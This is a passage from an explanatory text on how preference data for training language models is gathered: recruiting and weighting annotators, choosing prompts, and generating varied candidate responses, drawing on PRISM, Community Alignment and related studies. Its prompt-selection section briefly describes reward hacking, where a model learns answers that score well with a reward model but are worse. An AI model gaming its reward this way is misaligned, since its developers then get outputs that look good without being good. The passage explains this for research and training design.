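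The weighted figure is less precise because it relies heavily on 30 people. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{100^2}{30\times 2^2+70\times 0.571^2}\approx 70$$

The 100 answers are therefore about as informative as 70 equally weighted ones, and the margin of error on an even split grows from about 10 percentage points to 12. The loss increases quickly as a group becomes rarer in the pool. If the group had only three members, each would need a weight of 20, and the effective sample size would fall to about 8.

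Weighting can't show what people missing from the pool would have chosen. If nobody from a group joined, there are no answers to weight. The same problem occurs within groups. Doubling the weight of 30 online workers gives their answers more influence, but it adds no information about members of the same group who never work online.

Anthropic (2026) used quotas and weights in a survey of American attitudes to AI, which collected opinions rather than training data. The polling company YouGov recruited 51,993 people from its online panel, aiming for about 1,000 in most states, with quotas for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity. Similar numbers from each state make the results for small states more reliable but over-represent those states in the national total, so Anthropic weighted the answers to match census figures. The national margin of error was 0.6 percentage points. A simple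 random sample of about 27,000 people would have had the same margin, which suggests that the effective sample size was about half the number surveyed. The margin covers only chance variation, not any difference between YouGov's panel and other Americans.

### PRISM and the effect of who takes part

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* recruited 1,500 people through Prolific in late 2023. Samples matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender were available only for the UK and the US, and required at least 300 people in each. Even these were somewhat skewed compared with recent census data. For the rest of the world, the project ran 33 separate country studies with quotas, because Prolific's other workers were mostly in Europe and North America. The participants were born in 75 countries. The UK and US samples took up at least 600 places, which left an average of about 12 people for each of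 the other countries, far too few to represent any of them.

Participants first completed a survey that became their profile. It covered their demographics, their experience with language models and how much they valued qualities such as factuality and creativity. They described their ethnicity and religion in their own words because no fixed list suits every country. They also wrote a short description of their values and instructions for an ideal AI model.

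Each participant was then asked to hold six conversations. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about something that people in their community would disagree on. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. Participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and continued with the model they rated highest. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses.

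Participants' identities had some influence on what they talked about in PRISM. After accounting for conversation type, 11% of the tested links between identity and topic were significant at a level where chance would produce about 1%. Women and non-binary participants discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people, and participants from every other region asked about abortion less than Americans did. But people from different groups often asked similar things. In 84% of clusters of closely related prompts, the participants were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw would be. One cluster, "Does God exist?", had seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

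The choice of participants also changed how the models ranked. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences are probably noise, since random samples of 100 people barely separated the top ten models. Participants also chose their own topics, and topics affected the rankings, so regional differences may partly reflect what people asked about. For example, Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

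In another experiment, the PRISM team simulated panels of participants, had each panel choose the model it rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited other people. In the US and UK samples, panels of 10 or 20 people were more likely to choose poorly than panels of 100. A panel of 100 American men chose worse for the US sample as a whole than 100 people drawn from all of it. A panel of 100 White Americans, however, chose slightly better for the whole sample than a representative panel did. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would therefore have preferred the all-White panel, even though it chose worse for people who were not White.

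The most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the models they saw in the opening turn, so better recruitment could not have made one model suit everyone. The experiment also compared finished models, so it can't show how much a model's behaviour would change if developers trained it on feedback from a different panel.

PRISM's participants all spoke English and did paid work online, and they were disproportionately White, Western and educated. The dataset is therefore better suited to comparing its participants with each other than to drawing conclusions about people in Asia or Africa.

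### When the public helps to write the rules

Some projects ask the public for general principles rather than for thousands of comparisons. Huang and colleagues did this for Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges responses by a written list of principles called a constitution. Their 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes on statements about how an AI should behave, and could add statements of their own. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests they considered unsuitable for a constitution, which left 275 statements.

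Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. Huang and colleagues then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. If one group contains 80% of participants, a statement supported by 95% of that group and 50% of the other has 86% support overall but scores 0.48. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74, enough to pass the effective cut-off of 0.723. This scoring method stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also leaves out whatever the groups dispute. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that lasting disagreement stays on record.

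Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one written by Anthropic. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, but the public one put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and performed about equally well in language and mathematics. Human raters found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The public model's answers to opinion polls matched Americans' answers slightly less well, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this was because it declined to give an opinion more often. People may want a chatbot to be neutral rather than to share their views, so a model can follow the public's wishes while resembling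 the public less.

Chalkidis notes that Anthropic added a principle on disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3, and thinks it most likely came from this experiment.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

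OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, some drafted by a person and others by a reasoning model. After internal review, the company adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the update concerned the rules for generating political content. The participants influenced only what OpenAI was willing to change, and the company did not ask them whether the final proposals reflected their views. The 80% figure also needs caution because OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, so its rankings might have matched people's even where the Spec gave little guidance.

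Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI followed this up in January 2026 with *CoVal*, which released the criteria that participants had written or rated for 986 prompts. The criteria sometimes conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid religious commentary unless the user wants it, while another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the pool's dominant views.

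Hitzig and colleagues also tested whether the criteria worked for people outside the original pool. For new responses to 140 of the prompts, scores based on the criteria predicted slightly more than 60% of individual choices, both for 685 returning participants and for 297 new ones from 31 countries. This is encouraging evidence that the criteria apply beyond the original pool, but the new group was small. The researchers used the criteria to evaluate models, not to train them.

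The public had a smaller role in *Apertus* (2025), an open language model from Switzerland. Its developers wrote a charter of principles, asked 163 Swiss residents whether they agreed, and used a language model to apply the charter during training. Most respondents agreed with every principle, but people who approve a finished list might have written a different one. The wording of the question matters too. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) asked 51 people which of two AI constitutions they would prefer for themselves and, separately, which they would prefer for governing AI behaviour for the US population. Someone could reasonably answer the two questions differently, and only the second is about a rule for everybody.

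In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it uses to train Claude. The document lists staff and several Claude models among its contributors and thanks external reviewers, but it did not come from a public vote. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes Anthropic's later discussions with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these discussions might inform the constitution.

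### Choosing between the public and experts

When an answer can be wrong, expertise matters more than representation. Ten lawyers are more likely to notice an invented precedent in a legal summary than a thousand randomly chosen adults, and weighting the adults' ratings won't change that. But the lawyers may be poor at judging whether a client would find the summary clear.

Representation matters most when people disagree about what a model should value. PRISM's participants largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, rating them 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. Their ratings for value alignment averaged 54 and varied widely. Philosophers can clarify this kind of disagreement, but they have no special authority to settle it for everyone else.

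Rules about large-scale harm need both public and expert input. OpenAI's participants judged one conversation at a time, while its internal reviewers also considered whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. That is a good reason for expert review, but it doesn't justify leaving the review entirely to the company. In Anthropic's survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% for independent experts.

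When a rule mainly affects a small group, a representative sample will include few of the people with the most at stake. A sample of 1,000 adults would contain about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. Developers can recruit 100 instead, examine their answers separately, and give each answer a weight of about 0.1 when they need an average for the whole population.

### Pay, cost and privacy

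PRISM paid £9 an hour, and the task took 70 minutes on average. That comes to £10.50 per person and about £15,750 in total, or 23 pence for each scored response, excluding platform fees and the researchers' time. Huang and colleagues paid the raters who compared their finished models at least $15.50 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time. Pay affects who takes part, because people with better-paid alternatives are less likely to sign up, and quotas for age and gender won't correct this.

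A larger pool costs more even if the number of labels stays the same. Suppose each person needs 15 minutes for consent, instructions and a profile, and each comparison takes two minutes. Collecting 10,000 comparisons would take about 358 hours of paid time with 100 people and 583 hours with 1,000, or 63% more. The extra expense is easier to justify for contested questions than for those on which nearly everyone agrees.

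Detailed profiles also put annotators' privacy at risk. The PRISM team checked the text for personal information and banned data users from trying to identify anyone, but acknowledged that risks remained. With only about a dozen participants from a typical country, someone's age, religion and occupation might be enough for an acquaintance to recognise them and read what they said about abortion or their family. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing only broad age bands and regions, and restricting access to the detailed profiles used for weighting.

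## Choosing the prompts

A reward model learns from annotators' choices on one set of prompts, and developers then rely on its scores for many others. Its scores can be badly wrong on kinds of prompt it wasn't trained on, and reinforcement learning makes this worse because it steers the language model towards whatever scores well. Suppose the labelled prompts are mostly everyday questions, with almost no legal ones, and annotators liked confident, neatly organised answers. The reward model may then give high scores to confident, neatly organised legal summaries that cite invented precedents, and training will produce more of them. Exploiting a reward model's errors in this way is called reward hacking.

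### What missing prompts can cost

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a limit on this risk. They prove that a reward model's average error in use is at most its typical error on its own training data multiplied by a mismatch factor. One part of that factor comes from the responses and the other from the prompts. For prompts sorted into kinds, the prompt part is

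$$C_{\text{prompt}}=\sqrt{\sum_t \frac{u_t^2}{l_t}}$$

where u_t is the share of kind *t* among the prompts that users send and l_t is its share among the labelled prompts. If medical questions make up 20% of use but only 1% of the labelled prompts, the factor is about 2.2. Raising their share of the labelled prompts to 10% brings it down to 1.05. With no medical prompts at all, the formula gives no limit on the error. This is a worst case, and a reward model may still judge medical answers well if what it learned elsewhere carries over.

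The accuracy that reward models lose on data unlike their training data varies a great deal. In an experiment reviewed in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a reward model's accuracy fell only from 72.3% to 70.3% when researchers translated the prompts into other languages. It fell to 65.7% when they replaced some words in the responses at random. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found a much larger drop for reward models that judge text about images, from an average of 91.4% on the dataset they were trained on to 68.1% on others. Those datasets differed in their responses as well as their prompts, so the difference in prompts probably explains only part of the drop.

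### Where prompts come from

Annotators can write their own prompts, as they did for HH-RLHF and PRISM. This brings in subjects the developers wouldn't have thought of, but people inventing a question for a study may not ask what they would ask at work. The study's design also limits what they can usefully ask for. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* instructed models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, partly to reduce participants' fatigue, so the dataset provides little evidence about long documents or code.

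Logs of real use come closest to the prompts a model will face. WildChat, a widely reused collection of people's conversations with chatbots, supplied most of the prompts for *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models. About 70% of that test consists of human prompts that had never been released, which makes it a fairer check of coverage than a test built from prompts a model may have trained on. Logs can also supply the feedback. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model that learned from users' reactions in recorded conversations, without any annotated pairs, and matched or beat conventional reward models on standard tests. But logs only cover the people who already use a chatbot and the tasks they trust it with. They are also repetitive, and *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, capped WildChat at 35% of its preference prompts.

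Curated prompt collections are convenient and often already sorted by task. UltraFeedback, one of the most popular, combines several older sets of instructions and questions. A dataset that reuses such a collection will have the same gaps in coverage, and some of the prompts may appear in the tests developers later use to evaluate the model.

Synthetic prompts can fill a gap cheaply, since a language model can write thousands of questions in the voices of invented people, or personas, but the results are uneven. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an earlier set of open models, tested persona-based preference data for three skills. The data for following precise instructions improved that skill, but the data for mathematics and coding did not improve those skills and slightly lowered the average score.

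Most developers combine these sources. Olmo 3's final preference data used 259,922 prompts, about 16% for coding, 10% for mathematics and 10% for safety. Only 2.5% came from its dedicated multilingual source.

### Shared prompts or people's own

When annotators choose their own prompts, as in HH-RLHF, their judgements are hard to compare. Giving everybody the same prompts solves this, but whoever writes the prompts decides which disagreements can appear. For example, a team in California might never think to ask whether a Malaysian company should use Malay.

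Developers can combine shared prompts with self-written ones. Suppose 300 annotators make 50 comparisons each. If ten of each person's comparisons come from a common pool of 100 prompts, every prompt in the pool gets 30 judgements, enough for a rough comparison between two or three large groups. The other 12,000 comparisons can be on whatever the annotators want to ask. Developers can also show some of the self-written questions to annotators from other groups, which helps separate the effect of who asked from the effect of who judged.

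### Preparing the set

The first step is to remove near-duplicates, because a hundred versions of one question require a hundred labels but teach the model little more than a few would. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends looking for overlapping n-grams (runs of *n* words) or using MinHash, which gives each text a short fingerprint for estimating overlap quickly. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of n-grams two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. "How do I introduce my cat to a new dog?" and "How do I introduce my dog to a new cat?" contain exactly the same words, so their index for single words is 1. They share six of 12 two-word runs, for an index of 0.5. A question about getting a kitten and a puppy used to each other shares almost no wording with either, so developers need embeddings to catch that kind of repetition. They should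 record how many copies they delete, since the count shows how often people ask the question.

The next step is to sort the prompts by topic. The PRISM team turned each opening prompt into an embedding of 768 numbers, compressed it to 20, and used a clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar embeddings. The algorithm found 22 groups, which a language model then named, and left 30% of the prompts ungrouped. Such outliers are worth keeping because they include the unusual requests that are easiest to miss when collecting a dataset.

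Prompts on the same subject can call for different styles of answer, so it helps to tag them by audience, format and difficulty as well as subject. *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models with such prompts. One asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. A reward model from the recent Skywork-Reward-V2 series picked the response that suited the prompt in only about 70% of pairs.

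Dividing each category's share of real use by its share of the dataset then shows the gaps. Developers fill them through stratified sampling, which sets a quota for each category. For example, *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) took 4,000 prompts from five parts of UltraFeedback, with quotas from 500 to 1,200. It excluded a sixth part because that part overlaps with a common test of factual accuracy. The researchers also removed duplicates and set aside the test prompts before generating responses, so that no prompt would be used in both training and testing.

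Quotas that match real use leave very few prompts for rare categories, while equal quotas assign many prompts to requests that hardly anyone makes. Temperature-weighted sampling compromises by raising each category's share to a power below one and rescaling the results to sum to one. With a power of one half, a 90–10 split becomes 75–25.

Adding prompts to fill a gap in the data doesn't guarantee that the model will improve in that area. When Olmo 3's developers added more coding prompts to their preference data, scores on coding tests went down. They explain that the model learns from the difference between the two responses to a prompt, and the prompt's topic doesn't determine how clear that difference is. A nearly uniform random sample of 100,000 prompts was a strong baseline, although the best of nine hand-designed mixes beat it.

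### An early test of more prompts against more responses

In *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, Feifan Song and colleagues made one of the first direct comparisons between labelling more prompts and labelling more responses to each. They added two responses from other language models to each pair of responses in HH-RLHF, then built training sets with the same total number of responses but different numbers of prompts. They trained two small models on each set, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning used only the top-ranked response to each prompt, while preference ranking optimisation taught the model to favour each response over all those ranked below it.

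A reward model scored the trained models' answers, with these averages for sets of 48,000 responses:

| Model and training method | 24,000 prompts, 2 responses each | 16,000 prompts, 3 responses each | 12,000 prompts, 4 responses each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, whole ranking | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 |
| OPT-1.3B, top response only | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 |
| LLaMA-7B, whole ranking | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 |
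| LLaMA-7B, top response only | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 |

Half as many prompts with four responses each gave better results than the full number with two each in every row of the table. The same was true for sets an eighth of this size, though at that size three responses per prompt did slightly worse than two for LLaMA-7B. GPT-4's comparisons of the LLaMA-7B models' answers showed the same overall pattern. Song and colleagues suggest that a few prompts are enough to bring out abilities a model already has, while extra responses show it more clearly which answers people prefer.

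The experiment has several weaknesses as a guide to spending money on human annotators. A reward model ranked the four responses instead of a person, and another reward model from the same project judged the results, so the trained models may have learned preferences particular to those reward models. A larger set of candidates gave the first reward model more chances to find a response that the second would score highly.

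The budgets are also equal only if labelling costs the same per response. Annotators who compare two responses at a time need one comparison for a pair but about five to rank four responses. The set with 12,000 prompts would therefore take about 60,000 comparisons, and the set with 24,000 prompts only 24,000. With 24,000 comparisons, annotators could rank four responses for only about 4,800 prompts. Counting responses is reasonable if annotators rate each response separately, as in PRISM.

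### A measure based on n-grams

The number of prompts is a poor measure of variety when many are alike, so Song and colleagues proposed

$$d = r \times m^{p}$$

Here *m* is the number of prompts, and *r* is the number of distinct n-grams in them divided by the total number of n-grams. The power *p* makes each additional prompt count for less. They used two-word n-grams and set *p* to 0.5, so *d* is *r* times the square root of *m*. For a random set of 12,000 prompts, they report a *d* of 18.86. The square root of 12,000 is about 109.5, so about 17.2% of the n-grams must have been distinct (18.86 / 109.5 ≈ 0.172).

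Across training sets of 1,500 to 36,000 prompts, reward scores rose almost linearly with *d*, and a straight line fitted them much better against *d* than against the number of prompts. This supports the measure less than it seems to, because scores rise quickly at first and then level off as prompts are added, and *m* raised to a power below one follows a similar curve. Song and colleagues chose the power empirically and suggest choosing it for other datasets by finding the value that gives the straightest line. They don't report how well the square root of the number of prompts fits alone, so it is unclear how much the share of distinct n-grams contributes to the fit.

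Song and colleagues also ran a better test, which changed the variety of the prompts while keeping their number the same. Starting from 6,000 prompts, they added 6,000 more by repeatedly drawing two existing prompts and choosing the candidate with the lowest Jaccard index against them. This raised *d* from 18.86 to 19.75, equivalent to raising the share of distinct runs from 17.2% to 18.0%. Scores for OPT-1.3B were higher than with random additions in five of six settings, by 0.07 to 0.87 points, and 0.44 points lower in the other. The average gain was about 0.25 points. They describe the improvements as slight and say the exceptions may be normal fluctuation, which could equally explain some of the gains.

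The measure takes little compute but shares the weaknesses of other measures based on wording, so the Vendi score and NovelSum are better options for developers who have the resources to use embeddings.

### What later experiments found

Most later work supports using more prompts. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on solutions to mathematics problems. Training on 11,000 problems with five solutions each consistently produced a better reward model than training on about 1,400 problems with 40 each, although both sets contain some 55,000 solutions. They tested each reward model by having it pick one of up to 64 answers that a language model had written to each new problem. Performance rose almost linearly as they added training problems.

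DPO experiments support the same conclusion. Tulu 3's developers expanded a dataset of about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, each with four responses, to 383,000 pairs by forming more pairs from the same responses. On average, the resulting model was no better than one trained on 64,000 pairs, but adding new prompts did help. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes the 300-billion-parameter model Ling, reports that repeating prompts with varied responses slightly lowered performance.

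These results don't simply overturn Song and colleagues' finding. The extra pairs in Tulu 3 contained no new responses, while Song and colleagues added responses from other models. Hou and colleagues never went below five solutions per problem, so they can't show whether two are enough. Their solutions can be checked by computer, and GPT-4o rated the responses for Tulu 3, so neither experiment measured what the choice would cost with human annotators. Still, the newer models are larger and the tests broader, so a developer starting today would do better to begin with many distinct prompts than to follow the 2024 result.

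Tang and colleagues' theory helps to explain why the best division can change. They consider the responses a model generates during reinforcement learning. If every response costs the same and a new prompt costs nothing extra, their bound favours one response per prompt. If each new prompt has its own cost, the best number of responses is

$$K^{*}=\max\left\{1,\left(\frac{\text{cost of a prompt}}{\text{cost of a response}}\right)^{2/3}\right\}$$

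A prompt that costs eight times as much as a response therefore justifies four responses. Similar reasoning probably applies to human labels, although the formula isn't about them and a comparison needs at least two responses. For example, an annotator who has spent half an hour reading a contract might as well judge several summaries of it.

### When more prompts stop helping

Adding prompts has diminishing returns, which set in sooner in reinforcement learning than in reward model training. Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts for reinforcement learning and found that performance on most reasoning tasks improved quickly and then levelled off, even though the reward kept rising.

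Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saw this on a much larger scale at ByteDance. They added five million prompts to an existing million, and performance didn't improve. On about 90% of the new prompts, their reward model scored the language model's answers above reference answers that were supposed to be hard to beat. The researchers read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the references and had scored well through reward hacking.

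They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, which were harder to exploit, and trained on coding and mathematics first. Human evaluators gave the larger model, with about 150 billion parameters, an overall score of 67.6, compared with 64.4 when it was trained on the original million prompts. Keeping 20% or 50% gave worse results. This shows that adding prompts can do harm when the reward model can't judge the answers, but it doesn't show that a small set is best in general. A better reward model might have made many of the rejected prompts useful.

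Adding more preference data can also bring diminishing returns. For Olmo 3, scores on a test of general chat and another of logic puzzles rose until the dataset reached 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stalled or fell, while scores on competition mathematics were still rising at that point. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports almost no gain from adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set. But an eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 pairs from its curated collection beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on a well-chosen tenth of the prompts gave a better model than training on the whole set.

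Careful prompt selection accounts for only part of the benefit of curation. *AIR* (2025) improved a preference dataset in steps while keeping it at 14,000 pairs, and the average score rose by 5.3 points. Simpler annotation contributed 1.78 points and better responses another 1.6. The remaining 1.9 points came from prompt selection and other changes to the response pairs combined.

When a computer can check the answers, labels are free and the budget goes mostly to computing power. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found in *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) that the best number of responses per problem rises with the computing budget and then levels off, while the number of problems in each training batch matters less. They recommend more problems and fewer responses per problem when computing power is limited. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared five responses per problem with 64 and found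 that both reached similar peak performance, but five used less computation early in training. We can't tell from either result how many human opinions a contested question needs.

### Prompts in other languages

A dataset that covers every subject in English can still leave out most of the world's users. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) reports that DPO on mostly English data sharply lowered Tulu 2's score on a multilingual question-answering test, and suggests adding multilingual data to the training.

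Since then, researchers have found that much of what a model learns in one language transfers to others. According to *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025), reward models trained only on English can score responses in other languages, and developers can also translate responses into English before scoring them. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained models on reasoning tasks, each in one of eleven languages, and tested every model in all eleven. Much of the improvement carried over, especially between languages with plenty of written material.

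Transfer was weaker for Swahili and Telugu, where training in the language itself helped more. Training in Swahili also helped other languages, but by less. *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* (2025) likewise found that reward models trained on several languages beat those trained on one, but it tested only 11 languages. These results suggest spending a small budget on languages that gain less from transfer rather than dividing it equally.

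Translation is the cheapest way to get multilingual prompts. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) used a language model to translate 3,000 items from UltraFeedback into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. The translated sets are exactly parallel, so they are useful as shared prompts for comparing languages. However, the questions still come from English-language sources, and each pair of answers keeps the preference recorded for the English versions. A Swahili speaker might prefer the other answer or find the question odd.

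The evidence of strong transfer also comes largely from reasoning tasks, where the right answer is the same in every language. It gives little reason to expect that English data will teach a model how a grieving person in Dar es Salaam would like to be addressed. For that, developers need Swahili speakers to write some of the prompts and judge the answers in Swahili. PRISM doesn't provide this data because everyone in it took part in English.

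## Generating candidate responses that differ enough

Suppose 1,000 people judge four secular replies to the grieving user, and 400 of them would have preferred a religious one. Those 400 will still choose a reply, perhaps the warmest or the shortest, so the dataset will contain 1,000 sincere labels but no record that they wanted a religious reply. Recruiting more religious annotators or giving their choices more weight won't fix this.

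Developers usually produce candidates by temperature sampling, which draws each response independently from a model. The temperature sets how random the draws are. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each piece of text with the probability it learned in training, and lower temperatures favour the most likely pieces more strongly. Independent draws give a varied set only if the model already tends to write varied responses.

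### What people chose and what models wrote

To find out whether models do this, Zhang and colleagues compared people's choices with the answers of 21 leading models. YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose one of four responses. One was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers had picked the other three to represent two opposing values and a balance between them.

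Most prompts concerned two dimensions that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One dimension runs from traditional values (religion, family ties and respect for authority) to secular-rational values (reason and openness to social change). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions). Choosing a traditional or survival response scored 0, a balanced response 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression response 1. Each person's score on a dimension was the average across their choices.

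People's scores varied widely within every country but little between countries. The models then answered the same prompts, and a judge built on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced response. In English, almost all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people's scores were at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest model scores. The models leaned the same way, though less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some shifted towards traditional and survival values.

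The main analysis left out every choice of the default Llama answer, so the 41% figure doesn't mean that the other 59% of people disliked the models' answers. Americans picked the default answer 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from random picking among four options. When Zhang and colleagues put these choices back, people's scores moved towards self-expression but stayed evenly spread between traditional and secular-rational values.

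People's scores are also noisy. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two dimensions, so each participant would have seen around seven per dimension if the prompts were evenly split. Excluding default choices left the average American with fewer than three choices per dimension. Someone picking at random among the other three responses would get scores with a standard deviation of about 0.25, enough to scatter people with no firm values across the whole chart. Comparing each person's choices on two halves of the prompts would show how much of the spread is stable.

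### How often a set of four contains a traditional answer

Zhang and colleagues evaluated the models without those scores, by counting how often a set of four responses to the everyday prompts included at least one that expressed a given value. With temperature sampling, an average of 15% of sets included a response expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values.

If a model writes a certain kind of response with probability *q*, the chance of at least one in *n* independent draws is

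$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If four draws include a traditional response 15% of the time, the chance per draw, *q*, is about 4%. At that rate, developers would need 23 draws to have a 60% chance of getting one. They would need more in practice, because some prompts almost never produce a traditional response, and annotators would have to read many near-copies. Changing the temperature does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between temperature and coverage of values, since a model can vary its wording without changing the values it expresses.

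They used negatively correlated sampling instead, where including one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They had the model write all four responses together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and a rule for marking where each began. The instruction named no particular values, yet coverage rose to 60% for traditional responses and 53% for survival responses.

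One of the test prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" GPT-4o's four independent replies all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When GPT-4o wrote four replies together, one welcomed the chat as a needed break, another offered to talk through the task, a third suggested trying five minutes of work first, and the fourth said life isn't all about productivity.

Generating the responses together works because the model has already seen the first response when it writes the second, and a repeat is an unlikely continuation of a varied list. Separate calls all start from the same prompt and tend to produce the same most likely response. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case. When asked to choose evenly among several options, instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94%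 of separate calls, although they could describe the right distribution in a single call. For some tasks, the most likely option led by more than 14 in log-probability, or odds of more than a million to one. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

Sampling from more models doesn't help if they all mostly produce the same kind of response. If 21 models each write a traditional response 4% of the time, four responses from different models have the same 15% chance of including a traditional one as four responses from a single model.

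### Training on more varied candidates

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether better coverage helps a model learn. They took the opening prompts from PRISM, whose participants had often discussed values and controversial subjects, and prepared three datasets. The first had four responses per prompt that Llama-3.3-70B wrote independently. The second kept PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, an older group than the 21 in the survey. The third had four responses per prompt that Llama-3.3-70B wrote together.

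A GPT-4o judge replaced the annotators. For each of the four values, it picked the response that best expressed that value, as a person who cared only about that value might. The researchers used the chosen responses to adapt two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in four ways. Prompt steering put ten of the choices into the model's instructions without retraining it. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to write the chosen responses, and DPO and GRPO each trained that fine-tuned model further. The judge then compared the adapted and original models' answers to new prompts. A win rate of 50% means the adaptation produced no shift toward the intended value.

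These are the results for DPO on the larger model:

| Value to learn | One model, independent responses | 21 models, independent responses | One model, responses written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Across the three fine-tuning methods and both models, win rates with independent responses ranged from 43% to 68%, and most were near 50%. Zhang and colleagues report win rates of around 70% to 90% with jointly written responses. That range covers 17 of the 24 results, but win rates for secular-rational values were only 55% to 70%. Prompt steering was less reliable. For survival values, the smaller model's win rate was only 43% with jointly written examples, compared with 49% with PRISM's original responses.

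The first and last columns of the table give the fairest comparison, because only the sampling method differs between them. The middle column doesn't isolate the effect of using 21 models, because PRISM's responses were also shorter and came from weaker models. DPO is a fairer test than GRPO, because the GRPO runs used different penalties for drifting from the starting model. For survival values, the penalty was four to eight times as strong with independent responses, to stop the models from collapsing into refusals, and this left the models less room to change.

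The same judge both chose the training responses and scored the results. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, it was right about 86% of the time on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival dimension. Zhang and colleagues argue that its errors matter little, because the experiment tests only whether a model can learn the judge's preferences. This argument is convincing for the cases where the model failed to learn them. If a tireless annotator with a single fixed value can't teach that value by choosing among independent responses, real people with mixed motives will probably do no better.

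It is less convincing for the successes. A model might learn to mention family and tradition wherever possible, and a judge that rewarded this in training would reward it again in the test, even if a religious user found the answers tiresome. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their positive result is the weaker one because it covers only two dimensions of value, and they expect research on their human data to test it better.

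### The Community Alignment dataset

They collected that human data, a dataset called Community Alignment, in two waves during 2025. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. Each comparison is a choice among four responses, so it can supply three pairs for DPO. In the first turn of a conversation, Llama-3.3-70B wrote three of the responses together, and the fourth was a default response. In later turns, the model wrote all four together.

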